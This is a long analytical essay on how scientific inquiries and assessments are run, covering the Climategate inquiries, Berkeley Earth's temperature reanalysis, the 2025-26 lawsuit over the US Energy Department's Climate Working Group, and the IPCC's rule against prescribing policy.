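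The blogger Andrew Montford wrote the most detailed attack on how the 2010 inquiries made these choices. In *The Climategate Inquiries* (2010), he argued that the Commons committee, the Oxburgh panel, the Russell Review and Penn State had all worked hastily and accepted the scientists' explanations too readily. He was not neutral, having already published a book about the affair with "the Corruption of Science" in its subtitle. He wrote his report for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, whose chairman, Lord Lawson, had testified against CRU. Ross McKitrick, whose paper Jones had wanted to keep out of the IPCC's report, sat on the Foundation's academic council. However, Montford said that nothing he wrote implied anyone's guilt or innocence, and others could check most of his complaints. Not all the critics were sceptics. Montford quoted the German climatologist Hans von Storch, who thought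 that some of the inquiries, including the British ones, "blew an opportunity to restore trust".

The Commons committee looked into several of these complaints itself. After the 2010 election it had a new chair, Andrew Miller, and Graham Stringer was the only member remaining from the first inquiry. In January 2011 it published a follow-up report on the two inquiries that UEA had set up.

### Who commissions it

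An institution accused of wrongdoing has good reasons to start its own inquiry. It holds the documents, can tell its staff to cooperate, and must decide whether to discipline anyone. UEA announced the Russell Review within two weeks of the story breaking. But UEA had a stake in the result, as Penn State did when it investigated Mann. Penn State's findings gained credibility when the National Science Foundation's inspector general, who did not answer to the university, investigated the same matter and also found no misconduct.

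UEA tried to make its inquiry independent by choosing an outsider, Russell, to lead it. Its vice-chancellor, Edward Acton, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Russell was "entirely independent" of the university and of the climate debate, and the committee accepted this. But according to Times Higher Education's *Climategate inquiries criticised* (2011), the committee thought that Russell's team had invited doubts about its independence by letting UEA read the report before publication. Letting an institution correct factual errors is reasonable, but readers then need to know what it asked to change.

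Members of Parliament did not depend on UEA, but there were other reasons to question the first Commons inquiry. Its chairman, Phil Willis, told journalists as it began that "climate deniers" were using the emails to argue that CRU's science was poor. He later regretted the term, but Montford had reason to doubt his neutrality. Lord Turnbull, a former head of the civil service who wrote the foreword to Montford's report, said that only four of the committee's fourteen members attended the meeting that approved its conclusions.

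Turnbull also complained that the inquiries were hurried, although he had wanted the authorities to move "fast and decisively". Moving fast is harmful when it leaves important questions unanswered. The Commons committee had little time and relied on Russell and Oxburgh to cover much of what it could not.

### Who sits on it

Specialists often know or have worked with the scientists under investigation, while outsiders have fewer ties but may have to take a specialist's word on technical points. Montford thought only a minority of Oxburgh's panel could be expected to approach the evidence with "questioning objectivity", and pointed out that one member of Russell's team had worked at UEA for 18 years.

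Stringer wanted the 2011 report to criticise UEA for not including a "reputable scientist who was critical of CRU's work". He also objected that some members had connections with CRU or the alternative energy industry. His colleagues rejected the passage, but he was right that a critic should have been included. A critic would have known which explanations to question, and CRU's opponents would have found it much harder to dismiss a verdict the critic had signed.

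How much the panel members' backgrounds weaken a finding depends on how the panel reached it. Anyone can download the temperature readings the Russell team used and repeat the analysis, so its temperature curves are no less reliable because of who drew them. The team's conclusion that Jones had not been biased as an IPCC author depends much more on the members' judgement, so their backgrounds matter more there.

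### How it chooses its evidence

The sharpest dispute was over which papers Oxburgh's panel read. The panel said it had chosen them on the advice of the Royal Society. Montford replied that UEA had selected them, apparently with Jones's approval, and that the papers did not bear on most of the important criticisms.

He was right that the list came from UEA, which had consulted the Royal Society about it. An institution under investigation should not decide which of its work the investigators read, even if it chooses fairly. But the Commons committee rejected his claim about what was missing. Carbon Brief's *'Time to move on'* (2011) reports that the committee found the panel had not neglected papers on reconstructions combining tree rings with other evidence, and that the chosen papers "went to the heart of criticisms directed at CRU". The committee did criticize the panel for never explaining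 the selection, which let people suspect it of deliberately avoiding awkward subjects.

Montford and Stringer also objected that Oxburgh's panel had ignored CRU's work for the IPCC, the subject of some of the most serious allegations. This criticism of the panel is fair, but it applies less to the inquiries as a whole, because Russell's team examined the two disputed IPCC chapters in detail.

Critics had less chance to contribute evidence than the scientists did. The Commons committee limited written submissions to 3,000 words and did not invite McKitrick or Stephen McIntyre to testify. Montford exaggerated when he wrote that Russell's team interviewed only CRU scientists, but he was right that it interviewed none of their critics. In appealing to natural justice, the team considered fairness to the accused but overlooked how useful critics can be as witnesses.

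The Commons committee defended "hide the decline" by saying that the phrase meant discarding data "known to be erroneous". Montford pointed out that nobody had shown the tree-ring data to be wrong. Researchers had sampled suitable trees and processed the measurements in the standard way. McIntyre or McKitrick could have quickly corrected the committee's mistake. Jones had also told the committee that CRU discussed the decline in every paper on tree rings and climate, but Montford found two influential reconstructions, which Jones had co-written in 1998 and 2003, that did not mention it. Montford conceded that Jones's statement might be strictly true, because the two papers also used corals and ice cores, but their readers still got no warning.

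The biggest gap concerned the deleted emails. Montford complained that Russell's team had not asked witnesses whether they had deleted any, and the committee agreed that the team had not fully investigated the allegation. Acton told the committee that the emails still existed and UEA could produce them. The committee called it "unsatisfactory" to have only his word for this, and wrote that a firm conclusion had "proved elusive".

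Even if Acton had proved his answer, it would not have settled the matter, because a copy on a backup server does not show whether someone deleted the original to avoid releasing it. A review set up by a university was poorly placed to investigate a possible crime, but Russell's team could have explicitly left the question to the Information Commissioner. The team's statement that it had seen no evidence of such deletions deserves little weight if it never asked about them.

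### Whether it hears witnesses in public

Public hearings let outsiders judge the questions as well as the answers. They can also make witnesses guarded and put heavy pressure on someone whose career is at stake. Montford cited newspaper reports that the Commons committee had been asked not to press Jones too hard because he was close to a nervous breakdown. Montford thought only Stringer questioned Jones properly, while the members spent much of their time with Lawson and Benny Peiser asking who funded their Foundation.

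A public hearing does not guarantee tough questioning, but because this one was public, Montford could point to questions that nobody had asked. Outsiders could not do the same for the Oxburgh panel, which, according to Montford, kept no record of its interviews. The panel's whole report was five pages long. The Commons committee thought it read "like an executive summary" and wanted the panel to have published its working papers.

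Russell's team argued that public hearings were unlikely to add significant value and published notes of its interviews instead. The committee called Russell's review more comprehensive and open than Oxburgh's but still thought it should have taken evidence in public. Releasing a full transcript with the report would have answered much of this objection while sparing Jones a second public appearance. Notes are weaker than a transcript because the interviewers decide what to leave out.

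### Whether it judges conduct or science

Whether scientists were honest is a separate question from whether their results are correct. Investigators can test honesty by reading correspondence and interviewing people, but testing a result requires redoing at least part of the work.

UEA blurred this difference. In February 2010 it announced an "independent external reappraisal of the science" in CRU's main publications. The Commons committee expected Oxburgh's panel to determine whether CRU's work "has been soundly built", but the panel examined the scientists' integrity instead. In UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011), a summary of the follow-up, the committee said that the panel's purpose appeared to have changed and that this had caused confusion. Montford was harsher, writing that UEA had described the panel's job one way to Parliament and another way to Oxburgh.

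Stringer proposed a much more critical conclusion to the 2011 report. Climate Audit's *Sci Tech Committee Again* (2011) includes part of his proposed text. He pointed to proposals to raise taxes worldwide by up to a trillion dollars based on climate predictions, and argued that the accusations had needed independent scrutiny. He wrote that after three investigations, nobody clearly understood "whether or not the CRU science is compromised".

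Stringer was largely right that the inquiries had tested little of the science, but their failure to check CRU's results is no reason to think the results were wrong.

The rest of the committee preferred to "move on". Miller emphasised the inquiries' recommendations, and UEA said it was carrying them out. Its pro-vice-chancellor, Trevor Davies, told the committee that the university was funding new posts to help CRU keep earlier versions of its data accessible. Acton said that CRU would work more closely with professional statisticians. These measures addressed the causes of many of the complaints but did not establish what had happened to the emails. The decision to move on is best understood as a judgement that another general inquiry would achieve little. Anyone who still doubted the temperature record would learn more from a fresh analysis than from another panel's review of the old papers.

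### Doing the work again

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had started such an analysis in 2010. He was a good person to do it because he had publicly criticised both the hockey stick and the hiding of the decline. Nobody could plausibly accuse all the members and funders of his project, Berkeley Earth, of wanting to rescue CRU. The team included physicists, statisticians and Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had taken the critics' complaints seriously. Its first funding, a little over $600,000, came partly from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a climate research fund set up by Bill Gates. The foundation of Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had supported groups opposed to climate regulation, gave $150,000.

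The team combined about 1.6 billion readings from more than 39,000 weather stations, over nine times as many stations as CRU's 2006 record used. Its statistical method could use short and broken records, and it estimated temperatures between stations from how closely neighbouring stations usually agree. When a station seemed to have moved or changed its equipment, the team cut its record in two and treated the pieces as separate stations. This avoided the individual adjustments that had made critics suspicious of CRU.

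In October 2011 the team reported that average land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C between the 1950s and the 2000s, close to what CRU and the American groups had found. It also tested for two possible faults in the readings, which Russell's team had not done. Stations far from cities showed much the same warming as the full set, and so did American stations that volunteers had rated as badly sited. The team put its data and code online.

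Berkeley Earth did more to answer doubts about the temperature record than any of the inquiries, because readers did not have to trust CRU or a panel's opinion of it. But its first results covered only land, drew on many of the same thermometers as CRU, and did not address tree rings or freedom of information. They also did not convince everyone. Anthony Watts, an American sceptic who had organised the survey of badly sited stations, promised in March 2011 to accept whatever the project found, but attacked its methods when the results came out.

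### Applying the same standards to sceptics

Climate sceptics later ran an official review themselves. In March 2025 the US Energy Department created the Climate Working Group, whose five members included Curry and McKitrick. The group's report questioned how serious global warming would be. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it when proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. The public learned what the group was doing only when the report and the proposal appeared that July.

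Two advocacy organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups that advise the government to have a fair balance of views, hold open meetings and make their records public. Energy Secretary Chris Wright disbanded the group the day before the government's reply was due. The government argued that the law did not apply because the members had met only to exchange facts or information.

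Judge Young rejected this on 17 September (*Order*, 2025). He noted that Wright himself had invited the members. He also quoted the report's conclusion, which called for weighing the risks and benefits of a changing climate against the costs of climate action. He ruled that this was advice about policy and that calling the report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry". But he refused to order the immediate release of the group's records, because the plaintiffs could still challenge the EPA's final decision later.

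In December the government stopped contesting the claims against the Energy Department, and the court ordered it to hand over the records. These indicated that the group had met in secret at least 18 times (Smith, 2026, *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*). Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quoted emails in which a political appointee sent the members passages of the Clean Air Act to help with "targeting your work". In another email, the members were asked to update the science relevant to the EPA's finding. The plaintiffs had chosen these emails to make a case, so they deserve the same caution as the emails taken from CRU, but readers could check them against the other records the court had ordered released.

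The court ruled on 30 January 2026 that the group had not been exempt from the law and that disclosure of the records had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The judge dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. In Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs' Brief on Remedies with Respect to the Department of Energy* (2026), the plaintiffs had also asked him to annul the group's creation and order the group's report removed from the department's website. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists a declaration as the relief they obtained, and the report was still on government websites on the day of the judgment.

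The EPA withdrew its 2009 finding in February anyway, arguing that the Clean Air Act did not authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), it wrote that it was not relying on the group's report for any part of the decision, partly because of "concerns raised by some commenters".

Wright repeated some of UEA's mistakes and made them worse. Both had a stake in the results of the reviews they commissioned. UEA's panels included no prominent critic of CRU, and Wright's group had no one to speak for the mainstream view. Wright's group also worked in secret until its report was finished, whereas UEA announced its inquiries and Russell's team published its terms of reference and invited submissions. In the group's favour, its members had insisted that no official edit their text, and the department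 invited public comments after the report was published.

None of this shows that the group's science was wrong, just as Montford's complaints do not show that CRU's was. Critics had to make that case separately. In *The Fix is Still In*, Dessler (2026) describes a 450-page response in which he and other scientists found that the report quoted research selectively, left out contrary results and contained simple errors. Dessler is openly hostile and calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda", so his word alone should not decide the matter. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence separately and concluded that the science linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

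In November 2026 Dessler wrote that one of the group's authors had told him of a revised report responding to the criticisms. He argued that authors should not be the only judges of whether they have answered their critics, because people who have spent months on a text tend to dismiss complaints about it. A journal leaves that decision to an editor, and the IPCC gives its Review Editors a similar job.

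## Deciding what an assessment may say about policy

Judge Young treated the Climate Working Group's report as policy advice, while the government had called it a literature review. Anyone who writes an assessment needs to know what separates the two, and the IPCC's authors and member governments have argued about it for more than thirty years.

### How the IPCC came to avoid recommendations

The IPCC had no rule against prescribing policy when it was founded in 1988. Its founders asked it to assess the science, assess the impacts, and "formulate response strategies to meet the challenge of climate change". Târziu (2024), in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*, reads the third task as a request for clear information about what different strategies would lead to, not a request to pick one. The founders may have meant that, but "formulate" is an odd word for it. Working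 Group III did debate the merits of different policies while preparing the first report, published in 1990.

Several developing countries feared that Western countries, which dominated climate science, would use the IPCC to dictate the terms of climate policy (Pearce and Mahony 2023). In 1990 the negotiations moved to a separate UN body, the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which drafted the UN climate treaty. The IPCC went back to assessing research and promised that all three working groups would be neutral about policy. By the second assessment, in 1995, Working Group III had a blander subject, "Economic and Social Dimensions of Climate Change".

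The rule's history suggests that it did at least as much to keep scientists, most of them from rich countries, out of other countries' politics as it did to protect science from politicians, the purpose people usually cite in its defense.

Nobody told the IPCC's leaders how to carry out their tasks, and for the first few years they followed the WMO's procedures when in doubt. They had their own rules by March 1991, according to Târziu. The clause on neutrality appears in the principles that governments approved in Vienna in October 1998 and have amended several times since. The IPCC (1998) wrote there that its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though authors may need to "deal objectively" with scientific, technical and socio-economic matters "relevant to the application of particular policies".

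In February 2010, shortly after admitting its mistake about the Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information". Authors can avoid prescribing policy without being neutral, for example if they recommend nothing but describe one option's benefits at length and mention only the drawbacks of another. The UN General Assembly asked its AI panel for a non-prescriptive report and did not mention neutrality in the same phrase. Being non-prescriptive is a less demanding requirement than neutrality and easier to check, because a reader can search a report for recommendations but has to know the subject well to notice that it favors one option.

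### One finding written three ways

Suppose that authors have reviewed the research on petrol cars in some country and want to tell its government what they found. They could write it up in any of these ways (the example is invented):

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Prescription | The government should ban the sale of new petrol cars from 2035. |
| Bare fact | Petrol cars produce a tenth of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. |
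| Conditional | To halve emissions from cars by 2045, the government could ban new petrol cars from 2035, which would make a first car more expensive, or raise fuel tax every year, which would cost rural drivers most. |

Anyone who prescribes a ban has decided that the cut in emissions is worth what people must give up for it, and that a ban is the best way to achieve it. Research can inform both decisions but cannot settle them, because they depend on how much people care about future warming, present prices and the freedom to buy what they like. Stating only the fact avoids these decisions, but a minister who reads it learns nothing about her options.

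The IPCC's rule calls for the conditional statement. A reader who has no interest in halving emissions can still accept it, since it only describes what would follow from trying. It also gives the minister useful information, including who is likely to object.

It still contains choices. Somebody chose the goal, the two options to describe, and which people to mention, in this case first-time buyers and rural drivers. If the authors had looked only at cars because the available studies were about cars, a reader could easily conclude that better buses were not an option.

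IPCC authors have found ways to handle some of these choices. *Science for transformative change* (2024), based on interviews with 18 IPCC experts in 2020, identifies three habits that they believed kept their reports relevant without making them prescriptive. They write about options and consequences and avoid the question of who is responsible. They start from goals that governments have already adopted, above all those of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. And they describe climate change in terms that politicians already use.

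Starting from an adopted goal is the easiest of these to defend, because the authors can name the people who chose it. The other two are more doubtful. Keeping quiet about which countries or companies emit the most benefits those emitters, and the researchers who did the interviews thought this habit was mainly strategic. Borrowing the politicians' terms makes a report easier to use, but it also makes it harder to point out what those terms leave out.

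Another difficulty, according to one of the experts, is that a carbon tax can be very effective in one place and fail in another. Research on the tax therefore often looks contradictory, and authors find it hard to say in general whether it works. So an if-then statement about policy usually also has to state the kind of country in which the effect would occur.

### The probability at which a risk is "established"

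The democratic case for neutrality is that voters can remove a minister but not an IPCC author, so authors should supply the facts and leave the goals to people the public can remove. This assumes that authors can state the facts without relying on their own moral or political values, but many philosophers have long argued that they can't.

Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. As Richard Rudner argued in 1953, evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles. If both were equally likely to be sound, a manufacturer might reasonably ship the buckles and throw away the drug.

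Suppose a government must decide whether to act against a possible harm, and *p* is the probability that the harm is real. If it acts and the harm is not real, it loses one unit. If it waits and the harm is real, it loses nine units more than acting would have cost. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* from acting and 9*p* from waiting, so acting is better when *p* is above 10%.

The same reasoning works for any ratio of costs:

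| Cost of a missed harm, compared with a false alarm | Acting is worthwhile above |
|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 80% |
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as much | 20% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

Medical statisticians use this relationship in reverse, to work out what a patient cares about. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He must therefore think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

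Suppose the evidence puts the probability of some harm at 30%, and the scientists writing a report must decide whether to call the risk established. A government that thinks a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act at 30%, while one that thinks them equally bad should not. Both governments may well do nothing if the scientists write that the risk "has not been established", and both may act if they write that it has. Either way, the scientists have made the decision for one of the governments, probably without noticing. Even the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for probabilities can mislead, because its word for 30% is "unlikely", and many people would give up a lot to avoid an unlikely disaster.

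The philosopher Heather Douglas, a leading recent advocate of this argument, adds that scientists make such decisions well before they write a conclusion. Those studying whether dioxins cause cancer had to choose a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume that dioxins were harmless below some dose. Each choice traded the risk of wrongly condemning dioxins, which would lead regulators to shut down useful industries, against the risk of wrongly clearing them, which would leave people exposed to a poison. Rudner had argued that scientists cannot avoid such value judgements. Douglas goes further, arguing that they have a moral duty to make them carefully, because governments act on what scientists tell them.

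### Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others

The obvious reply is that the authors should have just written "30%". Jeffrey made this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He imagined that testers had found no active virus in a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. The probability that the whole batch was safe might then be high enough to justify injecting pet monkeys but not children. A mistake would have different consequences for the vet and the doctor, so there is no correct answer to whether a scientist should "accept" that the vaccine is safe. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to both would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the same probability and let each decide.

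The rule against prescribing policy fits an intergovernmental assessment better than it fits most science. A company testing its own belt buckles knows what it will do with the result, but the IPCC writes for 195 governments, including those of low-lying islands and oil exporters, and no single threshold could suit them all.

Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. But he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view and admitted that the view's difficulties might be fatal. Another of those difficulties is that nobody may know how to assign the claim a probability.

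The philosopher Gregor Betz has tried to defend the reply by dropping the demand for numbers. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* sorts the hedges he recommends into several kinds. Authors can weaken a claim ("it is possible that"), attach it to an assumption ("if the vaccine works equally well on people without symptoms"), or run the analysis under several models and readings of the data and report all the results. Betz's scientist might tell a minister that nobody can forecast the effects of either policy. The scientist might add that some outcomes are possible under the first policy and others can't be ruled out, and that some can be confidently excluded under the second, though many remain. Betz argues that authors can keep hedging until their claims are as certain as "coal burns", which everyone takes for granted when making decisions. The risk of error is then too small to matter, he argues,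 so the authors' values no longer matter either.

He cites the IPCC as a working example. Its guidance to authors defines six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to one with a full probability distribution, and specifies a different kind of statement for each, so authors can say when little is known.

Douglas's answer is a more general form of Rudner's. Whoever describes an uncertainty has to judge that the description is accurate enough, and how accurate it needs to be again depends on what would happen if it were wrong. This seems to me to answer Betz only partly. Some statements of ignorance are beyond reasonable doubt, and "we have not been able to rule this out" is often one of them. But authors reach that certainty by telling the minister less, and deciding how much less is a judgement about what she needs. They also have to choose which of the many possibilities they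 cannot rule out deserve a paragraph.

Another objection is that hedging can be a way of dodging responsibility. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, proposes a "no-passing-the-buck principle", under which scientists ought to offer their scientific judgement instead of leaving policymakers to form one. If a panel of specialists has read every study and privately thinks a model is unreliable, it does not help a minister by giving her the results of that model and five others and asking her to choose. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* sets a sensible limit on this principle. It argues that a scientific claim can help to justify a public decision only if it rests on standards of evaluation that people share. A panel should hedge a claim that depends on a standard many people reject, such as a view about which kind of mistake is worse, but say what it thinks when the disagreement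 is technical.

The IPCC's record suggests that hedging is harder in practice than Betz allows. Its authors tend to prefer findings they are very sure of. The 2007 physical science report left out the more extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were so uncertain, and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and others complained that this did policymakers a disservice. A city planning its flood defences might care more about a small chance of several metres than about a precise estimate of several centimetres. Bremer and Wagner (2025), in *A Model at its Limits*, found a similar problem with climate models. Asked why recent observations had exceeded expectations, the IPCC authors they interviewed said that some individual models had included such outcomes. But the IPCC summarises the models and leaves out the extremes.

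In terms of inductive risk, such caution implies that a false alarm is worse than a missed harm, even though it looks neutral and authors probably see it as ordinary scientific good manners. Many governments would make the opposite judgment. Authors can correct for this without recommending a policy by including the extreme outcomes and stating how little anyone knows about their probability.

### What "neutral" could mean

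The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown think the IPCC has caused some of its own trouble by using the word "neutral". They call its claim to neutrality extremely misleading and argue that misunderstandings of that claim have damaged the IPCC's work and reputation.

In ordinary speech, a "neutral" account of a dispute helps neither side. But if research shows that a subsidy has failed wherever governments tried it, an accurate report will hurt the subsidy's supporters, and a report that hurt nobody would be useless. "Neutral" could also mean giving every option equal space and praise, which would be unfair to the options that work. The IPCC instead tells governments that they need to act on climate change and describes various options without choosing among them. This is neutral between a carbon tax and a subsidy for wind farms but not between acting and doing nothing, so a government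 that prefers to do nothing has some reason to feel misled by the word "neutral".

In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, the philosophers Brown and Havstad partly blame the persistent gap between what scientists find about the climate and what legislators do on a failure to respect a trade-off between authority and autonomy. A public institution that wants more authority over decisions cannot expect to keep as much independence from the public. This gives people running an assessment a reason to hesitate before asking for the right to make recommendations, because the people affected could fairly ask for more say over who writes them.

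Several writers have tried to describe a role for experts that gives up strict neutrality without becoming advocacy. The best known is the "honest broker" of Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist. An advocate tries to narrow the decision-maker's choices to one, while an honest broker tries to widen them or at least clarify them. A travel guide does this when it lists every restaurant in town with its prices instead of recommending one. Pielke thought committees suited the role better than individuals, since few people can fairly describe options they dislike.

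The honest broker still has to deal with values that are buried in the evidence. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, accepts that social values help determine which questions are significant and which evidence is relevant, but insists that choosing those values is society's job. He wants experts to state each value as a separate premise without endorsing it, and then to work out several policy packages that serve different social goals. A report might give one package for people who put cheap energy first and another for people who put wild land first. Betz's hedging is similar, since he would allow experts to write that a policy is advisable *given* certain moral assumptions. He points out that Douglas also recommends attaching findings to value assumptions. The two sides disagree about whether the result counts as value-free, but they would give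 similar instructions to people writing an assessment.

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired Working Group III, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch developed the version closest to the IPCC's work. They compare assessors to map-makers who chart routes to a destination without telling anyone where to go. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a thesis on their approach, explains that they accept the argument from inductive risk and respond by leaving policymakers to choose among alternatives. They add to Pielke's account the idea that ends and means depend on each other. A government might commit to a temperature goal, learn that every way of meeting it requires burning crops for energy on a large scale, and decide that it no longer likes the goal so much. Assessors therefore can't treat the goal as settled. They have to show how the means would affect other things that people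 value, so that readers can reconsider the goal.

### The burning embers

The UN climate treaty commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but does not define the word. In 2001, Working Group II's authors tried to help with a diagram that became known as the burning embers. Each bar stood for a type of concern, such as damage to threatened ecosystems, and its colour deepened from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose. The authors blurred the edges between colours to show that the evidence was uncertain and that they had used their own judgement in combining it.

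They meant to judge only how severe the impacts were likely to be at each temperature, and to leave governments to judge which temperature was dangerous. Reviewers did not accept that they had kept to this. One, writing for the US government, objected that merely implying there was enough evidence to inform a judgement about danger came too close to prescribing policy. Others thought the diagram showed danger starting at far too high a temperature.

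The same thing happened with the next report. A US reviewer found the revised chapter much too normative, even verging on "theological", while a German reviewer wanted its authors to engage more closely with the proposed 2°C limit. A draft figure for the fifth assessment included dotted lines relating the embers to 1.5°C and 2°C. At the meeting to approve the summary, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the lines so that the figure would appear scientifically neutral.

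The complaints from both sides suggest that no version of the diagram would have seemed neutral to all the governments. American and German officials had different ideas about where science stops, as well as different policies to protect. The complaints don't prove that the diagram was right, since both sides can also object to a diagram that is wrong.

The American objection was too strong. If evidence about the severity of impacts is prescriptive because a government might use it to decide what is dangerous, then an assessment could include nothing relevant to the treaty. But the critics had a point about the colours. Red signals trouble, and somebody had to decide how many lost species or flooded homes would justify it. Acknowledging these value judgements openly was the right response, and some readers praised it. Others took it as proof that the rule had been broken. The promise of neutrality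 invited that charge, and a promise not to recommend a temperature limit would have been much easier to keep.

The authors could have kept the dotted lines without endorsing either limit if they had labelled them as figures that governments were discussing. Removing them made the diagram look more neutral but gave readers less information about the decision at hand.

### Pathways that rely on bioenergy

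The burning embers diagram was about which goal to choose. Since governments agreed on temperature limits in Paris, they have argued more about how to stay within them. The IPCC's critics think it has steered policy on that question without ever recommending anything.

Working Group III relies heavily on pathways, which are computer-modelled accounts of how energy use, farming and the economy could change over the century to meet a given limit. Many of the pathways in the fifth assessment, finished in 2014, depended on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers would grow plants, which take carbon dioxide out of the air. Power stations would burn the plants for energy, capture the carbon dioxide before it escaped, and pump it underground. Because BECCS on a huge scale would remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, emissions in a model could exceed the limit for a few decades,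 with the excess removed afterwards.

Nobody had tried it on anything like that scale. Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist, and Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, argued that the modellers were telling politicians what they wanted to hear, that they could still meet their targets despite having done little to meet them.

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C intensified the argument. Governments had asked for it as part of the Paris deal, and there were few studies of how to meet such a strict limit. In their chapter in Part V of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC (2022), Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist argue that the report therefore did less to compile evidence and more to help formulate proposals. Many of its pathways included large investments in nuclear power or carbon dioxide removal, and Lidskog and Sundqvist think that readers can and will take this as advocacy of those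 technologies. The report acknowledged that bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) was unproven and carried substantial environmental and social risks. But it presented those risks as manageable, and they did not affect which pathways it put forward.

The two sociologists also noticed that, although the report called for transformation of society, all four of its illustrative pathways assumed that economic growth would continue and that cleaner technology would break the link between growth and emissions. The pathways included changes to the economic and social order mainly as ways of supporting that technology.

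None of this is a prescription, because each pathway is a conditional of the kind the rule allows: to stay below this temperature, the world could do these things. Critics argue that a conditional can influence policy simply because it is the one on offer. They say that once an authoritative report includes BECCS in its pathways, officials begin to treat it as a serious option, investors and research funders follow, and the forecast helps to make itself come true. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen have used Edenhofer and Kowarsch's map comparison to criticise the IPCC, calling it a "corridor-maker" because its maps show only the routes that are affordable in certain economic models.

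Some evidence supports this. Since 2015 BECCS has appeared more and more often in national plans and scenarios, including those of the company that runs Britain's electricity grid. However, the order of events doesn't prove that the IPCC caused the increase. A government that has promised net-zero emissions needs some way to offset emissions from aircraft and cattle, and would probably have taken an interest in carbon removal anyway. The 2018 report also didn't present BECCS as unavoidable, since one of its four illustrative pathways left it out and assumed instead that people would use much less energy.

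Still, this is a more serious challenge to the rule than the burning embers. The embers plainly involved a judgement about danger, and reviewers from several governments said so. The judgements behind a pathway are harder to see because they are in a model's assumptions about growth, prices and the cost of a technology that does not yet exist at scale, which few ministers will ever examine. An assessment can reduce the problem by stating those assumptions next to the result and reporting whether the goal is still reachable without the most disputed technology. It can also distinguish options that are missing because they failed from those that nobody modelled. Modellers have begun to help by exploring scenarios in which economic growth is not the default aim.

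Lidskog and Sundqvist want the IPCC to go further and give policy advice, especially to national governments, which now set their own targets. Their chapter in De Pryck and Hulme also reports the view of David Victor, a political scientist who helped lead a chapter of the fifth assessment, that the IPCC has become largely irrelevant to climate policy because it seeks consensus and avoids controversy. Open advice would at least be easier to argue with than advice hidden in a model. But if readers already mistake a pathway for a recommendation, official recommendations would make it harder for them to trust the rest of the report. Lidskog and Sundqvist also concede that few governments would want an international panel to evaluate their policies.

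### How IPCC authors see the rule

IPCC authors mostly support the rule against prescribing policy. All 18 experts in *Science for transformative change* agreed with the distinction between policy relevance and policy prescription, and thought the IPCC had largely avoided prescribing policy. They agreed even though some saw the IPCC as a purely scientific body that supplies facts, while others saw it as a mixture of science and politics and did not mind. One expert contrasted the careful reports with the IPCC's leaders, who at the launch could sound "a little bit or a lot like advocacy".

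Gundersen, in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, also found that IPCC authors held to the ideal of keeping their values out of science, both when informing policymakers and when speaking in public. But some of their other beliefs, about the moral responsibility of scientists and the need to be useful to governments, were hard to reconcile with that ideal.

The most recent interviews show more unease with the rule. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Bremer and Wagner spoke to nine IPCC authors, four of whom had worked on all six assessments. They tended to agree that the rule made the IPCC more legitimate, and usually began by stating it as a matter of fact, but then expressed mixed feelings. Sometimes they felt that the findings clearly showed what governments needed to do and that the rule stopped them from saying so. In the early years, scientists could believe that good evidence would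 lead to action more or less by itself. After three decades of rising emissions, some now think they should be free to say what action to take.

These are small studies of people judging their own organisation, so they are better evidence of how authors understand the rule than of whether they obey it. About two-thirds of the experts approached for the 2020 interviews did not take part. Only three of the 18 who did came from the Global South, and six of Bremer and Wagner's nine participants worked in Europe. The shortage of participants from developing countries matters especially here because those countries were the ones that objected when the IPCC debated policy in its first report.

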